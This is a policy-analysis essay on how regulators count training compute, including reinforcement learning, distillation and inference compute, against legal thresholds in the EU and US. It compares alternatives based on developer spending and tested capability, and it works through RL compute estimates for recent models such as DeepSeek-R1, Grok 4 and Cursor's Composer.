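Developers also spend compute on other models whose abilities end up in the one they release. The clearest case is distillation, in which a small student model imitates a stronger teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. If that ratio held for today's models, which nobody has shown, a developer could distil a teacher trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP using only 6 × 10^24, under the EU's threshold. Distillation is common, and Meta used it to make its smaller Llama 4 models, partly by distilling a larger one called Behemoth. Synthetic data and reward models add to a model's capabilities in a similar way. Kimi K2's developers had models write whole practice environments for post-training, including the tools, the tasks and the scoring rules.

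Adding the teacher's compute to the student's total isn't an obvious fix, because a tiny model for a phone would then count as much as the large model it learned from. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer from the research lab of Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, describes the same difficulty for systems that chain several models together. Adding up the compute of all the parts can greatly exaggerate the risk, while counting each part alone can miss it.

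The essay's last argument is that a regulator who looks only at training compute would miss improvements made after training. Anthropic's Claude Code gives a Claude model access to a programmer's files and tools, which makes it a much better coding assistant without any further training. OpenAI's o3, the successor to o1, also did significantly better with tools than without them.

Even so, the writers don't want regulators to drop compute. They expect the most capable models to keep coming from the developers that spend the most compute, so regulators can still use the count to identify models that deserve scrutiny. Heim and Koessler similarly wanted a filter, not a measurement of risk. The disagreement is about how long the filter will keep working. If the operations that regulators count account for a shrinking share of what makes models capable, regulators may eventually scrutinize the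 wrong models.

### Thresholds tied to one way of building models

*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, which the policy writer Dean Ball published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in spring 2024, makes a more basic objection. Regulating firms by size, as American banking law does, works tolerably because firms generally want to grow. But compute costs money, so developers would want to get the same model with less of it even without a law, and a compute threshold gives them another reason to try.

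Ball thought this left regulators with two bad options. If they kept raising the threshold to follow the leading models, it would cover only the largest companies, while smaller ones would soon reach the same abilities with less compute. If they left it at 10^26, falling prices would bring much of the industry under rules meant for a handful of firms.

In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, Ball judged that SB 1047, which was meant to cover the next generation of frontier models, would probably have covered neither of the two versions of o1 that OpenAI first released in September 2024, so the bill was going out of date before it could become law. He called thresholds "brittle" when the method of development changes. Caputo (2025) adds that scaling laws gave governments a rough forecast of what the next pretraining run would produce, so they could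 prepare for it, and that governments lose this forecast when developers turn to other methods.

Ball's article is mainly about a different change, training one model across several data centres. This wouldn't lower the model's total compute under the law, but it would make the total harder to check, because each data centre operator would see only its own share of the work. Ball admits that nobody knows how far developers can take this. RL may suit this approach better than pretraining, since much of its work is running the model to produce rollouts, which is easier to spread across sites than training.

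He accepts compute thresholds only as a fair way to identify the models that the four largest companies will train over the next couple of years, and to get those companies talking to the government.

Cohere's primer also disputes the link between compute and ability, but its evidence is weaker than it looks. The primer condenses *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), an essay by Hooker, the head of the company's research lab. The primer notes that Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and that Cohere's own Aya 23 8B outperforms the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. These comparisons use parameter counts, not training compute, and the better model in each pair is newer. They show that methods improve and old thresholds become outdated, but they provide little evidence on whether compute separates strong models from weak ones in the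 same year.

The other half of Cohere's primer is about risk, and its argument there is stronger. A model that searches a historical archive can do much less harm than a similar one that summarises hospital notes, regardless of their training compute. Harmful material in the training data can also make a small model dangerous. Defenders of thresholds can accept all this, because they are mostly concerned with abilities that no model has yet. The two sides therefore disagree partly about which harms the law is meant to prevent.

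### Compute spent while the model runs

Reasoning models perform better with more compute per question, because they can think for longer or make several attempts. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord examines what this means for compute thresholds. He cites an estimate that a tenfold increase in inference compute, the compute used to run a model, improves performance about as much as a 3- to 10-fold increase in pretraining compute. The gains often level off after a few tenfold increases.

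In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs like one trained with 10^27 because it uses 10,000 times more inference compute. On the cited estimate, each tenfold increase in inference compute has the same effect as 3 to 10 times as much training compute, so four such increases have the effect of 81 to 10,000 times as much. Ord's example needs a factor of 1,000, or about 5.6 per tenfold increase, which is plausible on that estimate but not at its cautious end. The model's training compute would be a tenth of the EU threshold, but it would perform like a model trained with 100 times the threshold.

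Few people would pay 10,000 times the usual price for an ordinary answer, so Ord expects the danger to appear first in a small number of important tasks, where a user can afford an enormous amount of compute for one result. That user might be someone seeking information on how to obtain a biological weapon.

Ord suggests that the law could keep using compute by covering models above 10^26 FLOP of pretraining, and also models above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, if post-training has prepared them to use a lot of inference compute. Regulators would not have to decide how much an RL operation should count. But nearly all the leading developers now train their models to reason, so the lower threshold would be the one that applies to most of them. Ord also warns that the change would blur the clear boundaries that make thresholds useful.

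Regulators could instead supervise models directly as they run. Ansari rates twenty ways of doing this and finds that commercial technology already exists for fifteen. But none is adequate against a determined state that runs its own models, and anyone who can fine-tune a model can remove its built-in controls. This approach would therefore be least effective for open-weight models.

Like the joint essay, Ord does not argue for abandoning thresholds, since models with large training budgets can use extra inference compute too.

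Ord sees a different problem if developers use the inference compute internally, during training. A developer could let a model think at length, train a successor to give the same answers without the long thinking, and repeat the cycle. DeepMind did something similar with AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play Go far beyond human level, but it is uncertain whether this works for language models. The EU would count this compute, but Ord reads its rules as imposing duties only when a company puts the model on the EU market. A company could have a much stronger model in house without outsiders knowing, which Ord thinks strengthens the case for regulating the company itself.

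### Regulating the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the full case for basing regulation on the developer instead of on compute per model. Its sample law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The amount is illustrative, and legislators could count only spending on compute.

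A threshold based on company spending suits RL because a company's budget already includes everything that is hard to count for a single model, such as rollouts, teacher models, synthetic data and failed runs. Nobody has to decide which model these belong to or how much weight each operation should carry. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that need answers under a compute rule but not under a spending rule, such as whether repeated work counts twice when a developer restarts a crashed training run from an earlier point, and whether all customer use counts as training if a model keeps learning during that use. American states could answer these questions differently, so the same model might fall under the law in one state and not in another.

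Ball and Ramakrishnan's critique of compute is partly out of date, because they use "training compute" to mean compute used before RL. California and New York now count RL, so the objection that a threshold would miss it altogether no longer applies there. Counting RL does not help with RL runs that use little compute, or with o1-mini, the small version of o1. Ball and Ramakrishnan are almost certain that SB 1047 would have missed o1-mini, although it beat many leading models at coding and mathematics.

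Proponents of moving away from compute per model also want duties that apply to a company's work as a whole. Some risks, such as a spy stealing a training method or an employee sabotaging safety systems, aren't tied to any one model. A covered developer might have to report new dangerous abilities at regular intervals and before any major decision likely to add a lot of capability, such as adopting a new form of training. The law would then not need to define what counts as a new model, which is awkward when a developer does several RL runs on one base model.

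A company could try to avoid the rule by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already deal with this in banking and labour law by treating companies under common control as one. They also argue that so few firms work at the frontier that such a scheme would be obvious.

The objection about small firms with strong models is harder to answer. Suppose a start-up downloads an open-weight model and spends 10^24 FLOP on RL. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, that costs about $700,000, or a few million if RL operations are several times as expensive. However capable its model became, the start-up would still have spent far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread this widely. They recommend spending heavily to make critical infrastructure harder to attack, because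 strict controls on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They still think the largest developers would need their own rules in such a world.

That is a fair defence of a spending test for watching the frontier, but it leaves out the people who can use RL most cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan also mention mixed triggers, such as covering any company that has trained a model with 10^26 FLOP. Such a trigger would cover a low-spending company that did one very large run, but not the start-up.

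### Regulating by tested capability

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends starting with a rule's purpose. If the aim is to prevent misuse of particular abilities, legislators could sort models by their scores on tests of those abilities, such as finding weaknesses in software. A test would catch the start-up's model because the result doesn't depend on how much compute the company used or at which stage of training.

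Cohere proposes regulating models that score in the top percentiles of a regularly updated set of benchmarks, with separate rankings for different kinds of model. The threshold would rise automatically as models improved. But the rules would always cover some models, even if none were dangerous, and a dangerous model could lose coverage once better ones outranked it. Ord proposes that regulators test models with a large inference budget, since a model may be able to do more when given more time. He notes that the EU could rely more on capability under its existing law, because the Commission can already place a model in the stricter tier based on its abilities, while California's SB 53 does not allow this.

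The main reply is that a test can find an ability only once the ability exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous traits are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. They also worry that if a company comes under the law only when someone finds a dangerous ability in its model, the company has a reason not to look for one. The public currently depends on these companies to look.

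Testing before release would limit the damage, but someone must be required to run the tests, and that requirement needs its own, earlier trigger. For a large developer, the trigger could be planned compute or planned spending. A late trigger matters most for open-weight models, because a developer can't withdraw them after a bad test result. After release, someone else may also do the RL that makes such a model dangerous, and if they fall below every compute and spending threshold, nobody has to test the result.

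## How reinforcement learning compute is counted

Every rule discussed so far requires a count of RL operations, except those based on spending or test results. The three views first disagree on whether anyone can count them well enough. In 2024, Heim and Koessler thought the exact method of measuring compute hardly mattered, because the compute used for the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 30% error equals a little over two months of growth. Ball and Ramakrishnan were more concerned, and listed cases in which two honest developers could count the same run differently.

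A developer with good logs can count its RL operations fairly accurately, though this is harder than in pretraining, where it knows the amount of text in advance. Outsiders usually know at most how many chips ran and for how long.

### What goes into the total

The European Commission gives detailed instructions for counting compute in the annex to its July 2025 guidelines. Providers should generally count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The Commission thought training methods were too varied and changed too quickly for a complete list, so it gives examples of compute to include and exclude.

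| Compute spent on | Treatment in the cumulative total |
|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Counts |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | Need not count |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | Need not count |
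| Exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data | Need not count |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | Need not count |
| Training reward models, or value functions that predict how a rollout will score | Need not count |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | Need not count |
| Generating RL rollouts | Not named |
| Running a judge model to score rollouts | Not named |
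| Running the environments in which the model practises | Not named |

Rollouts are the most important gap in the list and the easiest to fill. In the Commission's synthetic data example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10. An RL rollout is also private text that a model generates for training, so by the same reasoning a developer should count every rollout, including those it discards before the update.

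If an RL run fails and is abandoned, and only the developer's staff learn something from it, its compute does not count toward the total, although compute used to generate wrong answers within a successful run does. The Commission gives no rule for a run that crashes and restarts from an earlier point, one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples.

The exclusion for research covers a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The figures for two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6% over slightly later twelve-month periods. Some of the remainder went to synthetic data, which the EU does count. Denain and Wu also warn that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs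 probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

The Commission defines training compute in two ways. The cumulative total applies when a provider works out whether a model belongs in the stricter tier. For models outside that tier, training compute means only the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". Generating a rollout makes an update possible, but the weights change only afterwards, when the model trains on the text, so it is unclear whether generation counts. In the earlier example, where sixteen rollouts were generated and four used, a developer would report 24 units of compute if it counted only the training passes and 56 if it also counted generation. The narrower definition governs the 10^23 criterion and the modification of ordinary models, so whether generation counts could decide some of those cases.

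American rules had a similar gap. Pistillo and Villalobos found nothing in the 2023 executive order about how to treat fine-tuning, although Epoch AI read the order as counting post-training compute.

### Two ways to calculate it

Within the 30% margin, providers may use any method, and the Commission expects them to document their assumptions. It describes two common methods.

In the hardware method, the developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, each chip's peak FLOP per second, and utilisation, the average fraction of that peak the chips achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, training a language model took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, each with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, that comes to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

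The architecture method calculates compute from the model, using six operations per parameter per training token for an ordinary large language model. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, so it makes sense to count only the active ones. EngGPT2, a model from the Italian technology company Engineering Group, has 16 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any token.

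The two methods are often not independent, because engineers usually calculate utilisation by dividing the operations predicted by the architecture formula by the number the chips could perform at peak speed in the same time. A developer who puts that figure into the hardware method gets the architecture estimate back, apart from rounding.

The Commission also tells providers to count every operation equally, whatever the length of the numbers involved, without the draft treaty's 16-bit conversion. This matters in the hardware method because chips process shorter numbers faster. Denain and Wu use a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second for Nvidia's H800 chip with 16-bit numbers and 1.513 × 10^15 with 8-bit numbers. At the same utilisation, an hour of 8-bit work therefore counts for about 50% more compute than an hour of 16-bit work.

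The larger RL compute is relative to pretraining, the less error in the RL count the 30% margin allows. If a developer counts its pretraining correctly but reports only half of its RL compute, the true total stays within 30% of the reported total until RL reaches about 86% of pretraining compute. Above that level, developers have to count RL more carefully to stay within the margin.

### The formula for reinforcement learning

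The architecture method needs a small change for RL, because writing a token adds about two operations per active parameter to the six for training on it. The total is therefore

RL compute ≈ active parameters × (2 × tokens generated + 6 × tokens trained on).

If the developer trains once on every token, the total is eight operations per parameter per token. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this figure to compare ways of dividing compute between pretraining and RL in a 124-million-parameter model.

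A model with 2 × 10^10 active parameters that generates 10^12 tokens during RL, or a hundred million rollouts of 10,000 tokens each, would use 4 × 10^22 FLOP for generation and 1.2 × 10^23 for training. The total is 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1.6% of the EU's 10^25 threshold. Training twice on each rollout would raise the compute from eight to fourteen FLOP per active parameter per token, and the total to 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

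The Commission's general formula can mislead when applied to RL. In the explanation, the provider multiplies the operations in a full pass, forward and backward, by the number of full passes. In the formula printed below it, the provider multiplies by the number of forward passes. The two agree for pretraining, where a backward pass follows every forward pass. In RL, a developer who took the printed formula literally would count six operations per parameter for generating each token and six more for training on it. The total of twelve overstates the compute by half, because generating a token takes only two.

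Song and colleagues count the tokens of both the prompt and the answer, because the model processes both. They leave out padding, restarts, generated text that the trainer never used, and the extra compute for attention in long texts, among other things. The Commission would also leave out evaluation and recomputation, but its reasoning on synthetic data implies that the unused text should count. None of this matters much in an experiment on a small model, but unused text could be the largest item in a commercial run where the developer throws away most of the rollouts.

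Compute is hardest to count for tasks that use tools. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters, the legal and news information company, trained a model to do legal research over many turns. After each turn, the system sends the whole conversation back to the model, including retrieved documents. Suppose a conversation has ten turns and each adds 2,000 tokens. The final text is 20,000 tokens long, but a model that reread everything at every turn would process 110,000. Counting the rereading would more than double the compute for that rollout, from 160,000 operations per active parameter to 340,000. Servers can avoid most of the rereading by storing intermediate results, so the right count depends on how the developer sets up its software.

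### Operations and chip time

A developer can count tokens, but budgets and invoices are in GPU-hours, and converting between the two requires knowing the utilisation. On a chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, the 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP of the example take about 148,000 GPU-hours at 30% utilisation and about 444,000 at 10%.

RL usually runs at the low end. Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026), in *EngGPT2*, measured each stage of their training. They attribute the low utilisation in post-training to frequent synchronisation, small batches and evaluation steps, as well as the slow generation of text. Published figures still differ a great deal:

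| Source | Pretraining | RL or other post-training | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 50% | None given | Assumed in examples |
| Denain and Wu, main text | 15 to 35% | 5 to 20% | Assumed |
| Denain and Wu, appendix | 15 to 35% | 1 to 10% | Assumed |
| Ciarfaglia and colleagues | 21% | Well below 10% | Measured |
| Chen and colleagues | 85% (further pretraining of an existing model) | 35% and 56% in two RL stages | Measured on a smaller model |

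Denain and Wu use different figures for RL in their main text and appendix, and they do not explain why. The same RL run would take two to five times as many GPU-hours under the appendix's figures as under the main text's.

RL's share of training compute is larger in GPU-hours than in FLOP because RL runs at lower utilisation than pretraining. If a developer uses 9 × 10^23 FLOP for pretraining at 30% utilisation and 10^23 for RL at 10%, RL accounts for 10% of the FLOP and 25% of the GPU-hours. At 35% utilisation for pretraining and 5% for RL, the widest gap that Denain and Wu's main ranges allow, RL accounts for 44% of the GPU-hours. A developer that uses half of its GPU-hours for RL, at 10% utilisation against 30% for pretraining, uses only a quarter of its FLOP for RL.

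EngGPT2 is a real, small-scale example. Ciarfaglia and colleagues used about 4,000 of roughly 253,000 GPU-hours for post-training, which was 1.6% of the GPU-hours but about 0.6% of the FLOP. The 0.6% figure is the relevant one because the legal thresholds are in FLOP.

The Thomson Reuters figures are well above Denain and Wu's range. Chen and colleagues report 35% utilisation in the first RL stage, which had short and varied tasks, and 56% in the second, where the tasks were longer and more uniform. I would treat these figures with some caution, because Chen and colleagues measured them on their smaller model and applied them to the larger one. The spread was plus or minus 16.5 points in the first stage and 19.3 in the second, and both exceed the Commission's 30% margin relative to the averages. If the spreads describe variation from one moment to the next, though, the average over a whole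 run could be much more certain.

A larger doubt is whether the hardware method used by Chen and colleagues overstates the compute. Before RL, Thomson Reuters trained the larger model further on a budget of 200 billion tokens of text. The architecture formula multiplies six operations by the number of active parameters and the number of tokens. With 17 billion active parameters, it gives about 2 × 10^22 FLOP for that stage. Chen and colleagues report 2.5 × 10^23 from the hardware method, about twelve times as much. To match the formula, utilisation would have to be about 7%, not 85%. Part of the gap may come from work that the formula leaves out. Another possible cause is that monitoring software often reports the share of time in which a chip is doing anything, which can be close to 100% while the chip performs a small fraction of its peak operations. The paper introduces the architecture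 method as a cross-check but gives no result for it. The two methods agree much better for EngGPT2, which has 3 billion active parameters and was trained on 2.5 trillion tokens. The formula gives 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP, about a fifth below the reported total.

If the RL figures have the same problem, Thomson Reuters has overstated its RL compute. At the 5 to 20% that Denain and Wu assume, the same chips would have performed only 10 to 40% of the reported operations in the same time. For a regulator, overstating compute is safer than understating it, but it would still distort comparisons with other developers' totals.

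### Judges, environments and teachers

The annex leaves open whether running a judge model counts. It probably does, because the general rule covers everything that contributes to capabilities, and without the judge's scores the model would have nothing to learn from. A developer could still argue that scoring is a kind of evaluation, which need not count. Chen and colleagues included judge models, counting the 32 chips that ran them as a separate block. By their figures, the judges took about an eighth of all RL compute for the larger model and about a fifth for the smaller one. These shares are rough because they applied the RL stage's utilisation to the judges as well.

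They had that choice because they ran the judges on their own chips. A developer who pays another company to score rollouts may not know the judge model's size or what hardware it runs on, and would then need that company's help to use either of the Commission's methods.

Environments are a smaller problem for a count in FLOP. Software tests, databases and simulated websites mostly run on ordinary processors and involve few floating-point operations, so leaving them out barely changes the total. They can be slow, however, and making chips wait for them lowers the utilisation of the whole run. Environments that contain another language model, such as one playing a customer, are an exception, because that model's compute raises the same question as a judge's. In the Thomson Reuters system, the model in training also condenses the documents it retrieves, so a careful count should include those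 passes.

Distillation could exclude far more compute from the total. Suppose a developer spends 10^24 FLOP on RL for a large teacher model with 10^11 active parameters, and the teacher then writes 10^11 tokens of worked solutions, which takes 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A student with 2 × 10^10 active parameters trains on them once, for another 1.2 × 10^22. Under the annex, the student's total rises by 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP, but the 10^24 spent on the teacher's RL is not counted. The Commission applies this exclusion even when the teacher is an earlier version of the same model. If the developer had merged the two models' weights instead, it would have had to include the compute for both. This difference is hard to justify by what ends up in the finished model, but there is a practical reason for it. The developer of a small model may not know how much compute went into another developer's teacher.

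### Who checks the figure

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United Kingdom and, under the revoked order, the United States all relied on figures reported by companies and had no independent technical way to check them.

The EU's AI Office can request a model's technical documentation, which includes the computational resources used. According to the European Commission's answers on the guidelines, providers of free and open-source models may be exempt from keeping this documentation, unless the model is in the stricter tier. A company that estimates its open model is just under the threshold may therefore not have to keep the records that would show whether it counted correctly. The request that every provider document its estimate appears only in the non-binding guidelines.

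Outsiders often have less information. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) noted that developers had not disclosed FLOP for most well-known commercial models, so published figures were third-party estimates. Engineering Group and Thomson Reuters have since published breakdowns by stage for models that both companies say used far less than 10^25 FLOP. Readers can see the twelvefold gap in the Thomson Reuters figures only because the company also published its token budget and chip numbers.

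Defenders of compute thresholds expect cloud providers to check reported figures, but billing records supply only three of the four numbers in the hardware method. The missing number is utilisation, which is the least certain of the four for RL. Each provider's records also cover only its own business, so they leave out data centres that developers own. Some providers could also classify workloads automatically. Ansari cites classifiers that, in cooperative settings, recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. RL may be harder to recognise because it spends much of its time generating text, which looks a lot like serving customers.

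Counting operations on the chip itself would supply the missing number. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, but they were built for debugging, and someone with access to the chip's firmware could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop tamper-resistant metering, which would then take another 4 years to spread widely enough. A meter would also record failed runs, evaluations and recomputation, and the regulator would still need the developer to say which operations belong to which model.

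## How large the reinforcement learning share has become

Few developers publish the token counts or chip-hours needed to calculate RL compute exactly. They more often announce a multiple, such as ten times more RL than for the previous model, and outsiders estimate the rest from chip counts or training steps. A multiple alone doesn't give the RL share, because a tenfold increase could take RL from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute or from 10% to 100%.

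According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training until around September 2024, when OpenAI released o1.

### The first reasoning models

OpenAI's o3 followed o1 by about four months. In the o3 launch video, OpenAI showed a chart of both models' scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, plotted against compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, published in May 2025, interprets the chart as showing that the final o3 used ten times as much compute as o1.

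The presenters did not explain what the compute axis measured. Epoch AI concluded that it almost certainly covered reasoning training only, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart had about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25%. That score would be very unlikely if the axis also included pretraining. OpenAI reported the tenfold increase, but Epoch AI inferred that it refers to reasoning training alone.

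If o1's extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, as researchers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI estimated, then o3's RL used at most about as much compute as pretraining GPT-4o. This comparison also assumes that GPT-4o was the base model for o3. *RL environments and RL for science*, by the chip-industry analysts at SemiAnalysis, asserts that it was, and that OpenAI also used GPT-4o as the base for the GPT-5 series.

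Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek-R1's RL stage used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 20% of the roughly 3 × 10^24 used to pretrain its base model, DeepSeek-V3. The estimate assumes about two trillion generated tokens and puts the cost at around $1 million. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* presents this as cheap, since leading labs often spend tens of millions of dollars on pretraining one model. DeepSeek has also published its own figure, which readers can compare with Epoch AI's estimate.

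DeepSeek later published a much lower cost. In the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* printed in September 2025, the company gave $294,000, assuming each H800 chip rents for $2 per hour, which comes to 147,000 chip-hours. Even if the chips had run at their full 16-bit speed the whole time, they would have performed only about 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP, less than Epoch AI's estimate. At the 5 to 20% utilisation that Denain and Wu assume for RL, the total falls to between 2.6 × 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, which is 1 to 3.5% of V3's pretraining compute.

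The ratio is about 5% by cost, because pretraining V3 cost around $6 million at the same rental price. Epoch AI's figure of a fifth therefore looks several times too high, and R1 probably generated far fewer than two trillion tokens.

Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning were trained with even less RL relative to pretraining. Nvidia reported 140,000 H100-hours for the RL stage of its model, which has 253 billion parameters and derives from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Assuming 30% utilisation, Epoch AI estimated that this stage took about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.4% of the 4 × 10^25 that Meta used for the original model. Nvidia generated the rollouts with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak speed is about twice as high, but doubling the estimate would still put it below 1%.

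Microsoft reported training Phi-4-reasoning with RL for 90 steps, each with 64 problems and eight attempts per problem, or 46,080 rollouts in all. Epoch AI read an average rollout length of 10,000 tokens from a graph in Microsoft's paper and calculated a total of 460 million tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training the 14-billion-parameter model on those tokens takes about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Generating them takes another two operations per parameter per token, which raises the total to about 5 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 0.01% of the compute used for pretraining.

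Nvidia and Microsoft both produced competitive reasoning models with very little RL compute, partly because they built on other companies' training. Before the RL stage, they fine-tuned their models on examples of good reasoning, many of them written by other models. Nvidia used examples from DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft used some from OpenAI's o3-mini. Much of the RL behind their models therefore happened when these teacher models were trained, and the European Commission lets developers leave that compute out of their own totals. A low RL share in one model does not show that RL was a small part of the effort behind it.

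These small numbers are consistent with a January 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which Epoch AI quotes. He wrote that every company was spending little on RL, and that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He expected companies to raise their spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. At DeepSeek-V3's pretraining cost per FLOP, hundreds of millions of dollars would buy more than 10^26 FLOP. Amodei knew Anthropic's budget but presumably had to guess its competitors' budgets, and he did not tie the sums to particular models.

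### Grok 4 and GPT-5

Elon Musk's company xAI announced a much larger run in July 2025. According to *Grok 4* (2025), xAI used Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs, to run RL "at pretraining scale", with more than ten times the compute "used previously". For its earlier model, Grok 3, xAI had used RL mainly on mathematics and code, and it extended RL to many more fields for Grok 4. The announcement gives no FLOP figure.

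The company also did not specify whose previous runs it meant. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* put the figure at ten times Grok 3's RL compute. R&D World reported that Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder, had claimed ten times more RL compute than any rival. The comparison with Grok 3 is easier to believe because xAI had its own figures, while rivals did not publish theirs.

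Outside estimates of Grok 4's training compute mostly cover the total. Epoch AI estimated that the training took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, based on known details about Grok 3 and assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up. It also estimated the compute at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which it called the largest known training run. The two compute estimates are consistent only if the chips averaged about 57% of their 16-bit peak speed. That is higher than the rates Denain and Wu assume for pretraining and several times the rates they assume for RL.

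If xAI instead divided the chip-hours equally between pretraining at 35% utilisation and RL at 10%, the total would be about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and RL would account for 22% of it. "Pretraining scale" could therefore mean an RL share of around a fifth if xAI was comparing chip time, or about half if it was comparing operations.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released the following month, shows that the RL share can rise without much larger RL runs. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI gave no separate RL figure but illustrated the idea with round numbers. If a developer cuts pretraining from $200 million to $20 million and still spends $2 million on post-training, now with newer methods, post-training rises from 1% of the budget to 9%.

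Epoch AI thinks OpenAI kept the base model small because it lacked the time, practice tasks and spare compute for experiments to scale up reinforcement learning on a model the size of GPT-4.5. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors, including Anthropic, whose models had consistently been better at coding. Including experiments, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, since its spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

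### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has given the most explicit ratios. In *Introducing Composer 1.5* (9 February 2026), it reported that it had scaled RL 20 times further on the same pretrained model it had used for Composer 1, released a few months earlier, and that post-training had taken more compute than pretraining the base model.

If nearly all of that post-training was RL, RL's share of training compute was more than half, and Composer 1's RL would have used at least about 5% as much compute as pretraining. But Cursor did not name the base model or the unit of compute. If it compared GPU-hours, the RL share in FLOP could be nearer a quarter. RL also needs less compute to match pretraining when the base model is modest. For a model pretrained with 10^24 FLOP, another 10^24 FLOP of RL is enough.

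For the next version, Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor first continued the pretraining on data that was mostly code, then ran RL on coding tasks in environments that imitate real sessions in its editor.

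Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the compute spent on Composer 2, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Cursor's own training therefore used about three times as much compute as the base model's. This is an upper limit on the ratio of RL to pretraining compute, because Cursor's share also includes continued pretraining.

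Cursor built Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, from the same Kimi checkpoint. Cursor says 85% of the compute went to additional training and RL. Build Fast with AI (2026), a website about AI tools, describes Cursor's chart as splitting the other 15% equally between Kimi K2 and the later work that turned it into Kimi K2.5. By that split, Cursor's own training was about 5.7 times as large as Moonshot's. Since the base was the same, Cursor's training compute must have grown about 1.9-fold between March and May, if Cursor calculated both percentages in the same way.

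Cursor's methods suggest that the extra compute went to more tasks, harder tasks and longer rollouts. In RL for Composer 2, the model never trained on the same problem twice, so a longer run needed new problems. As training went on, the model started to solve most of them, which left it less to learn from. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company therefore chose and created harder tasks during the run and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. Rollouts can now span hundreds of thousands of tokens.

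Long rollouts use a lot of compute. With 32 billion active parameters and eight operations per parameter per token, a 200,000-token rollout takes about 5 × 10^16 FLOP, even without reprocessing any of the conversation. Twenty million such rollouts take about 10^24 FLOP.

Cursor's next model may have a lower RL share even if its RL run is larger. Cursor is training it from scratch with SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX, so the total compute will include all of the pretraining. Cursor announced ten times as much total compute, while The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model* reported in June 2026 that it would be ten to twenty times as much.

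### Other recent models

Two other developers have described larger RL efforts without giving a ratio to pretraining. Cognition, which makes coding agents, trained SWE-1.6 from the same pretrained model as its predecessor. Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, write that they scaled their infrastructure to "unlock two orders of magnitude more compute". That describes how much compute the system could handle, and the run was still going when they wrote. For Grok 4.5, xAI described RL on hundreds of thousands of tasks, with rollouts that could last many hours and training across tens of thousands of GPUs.

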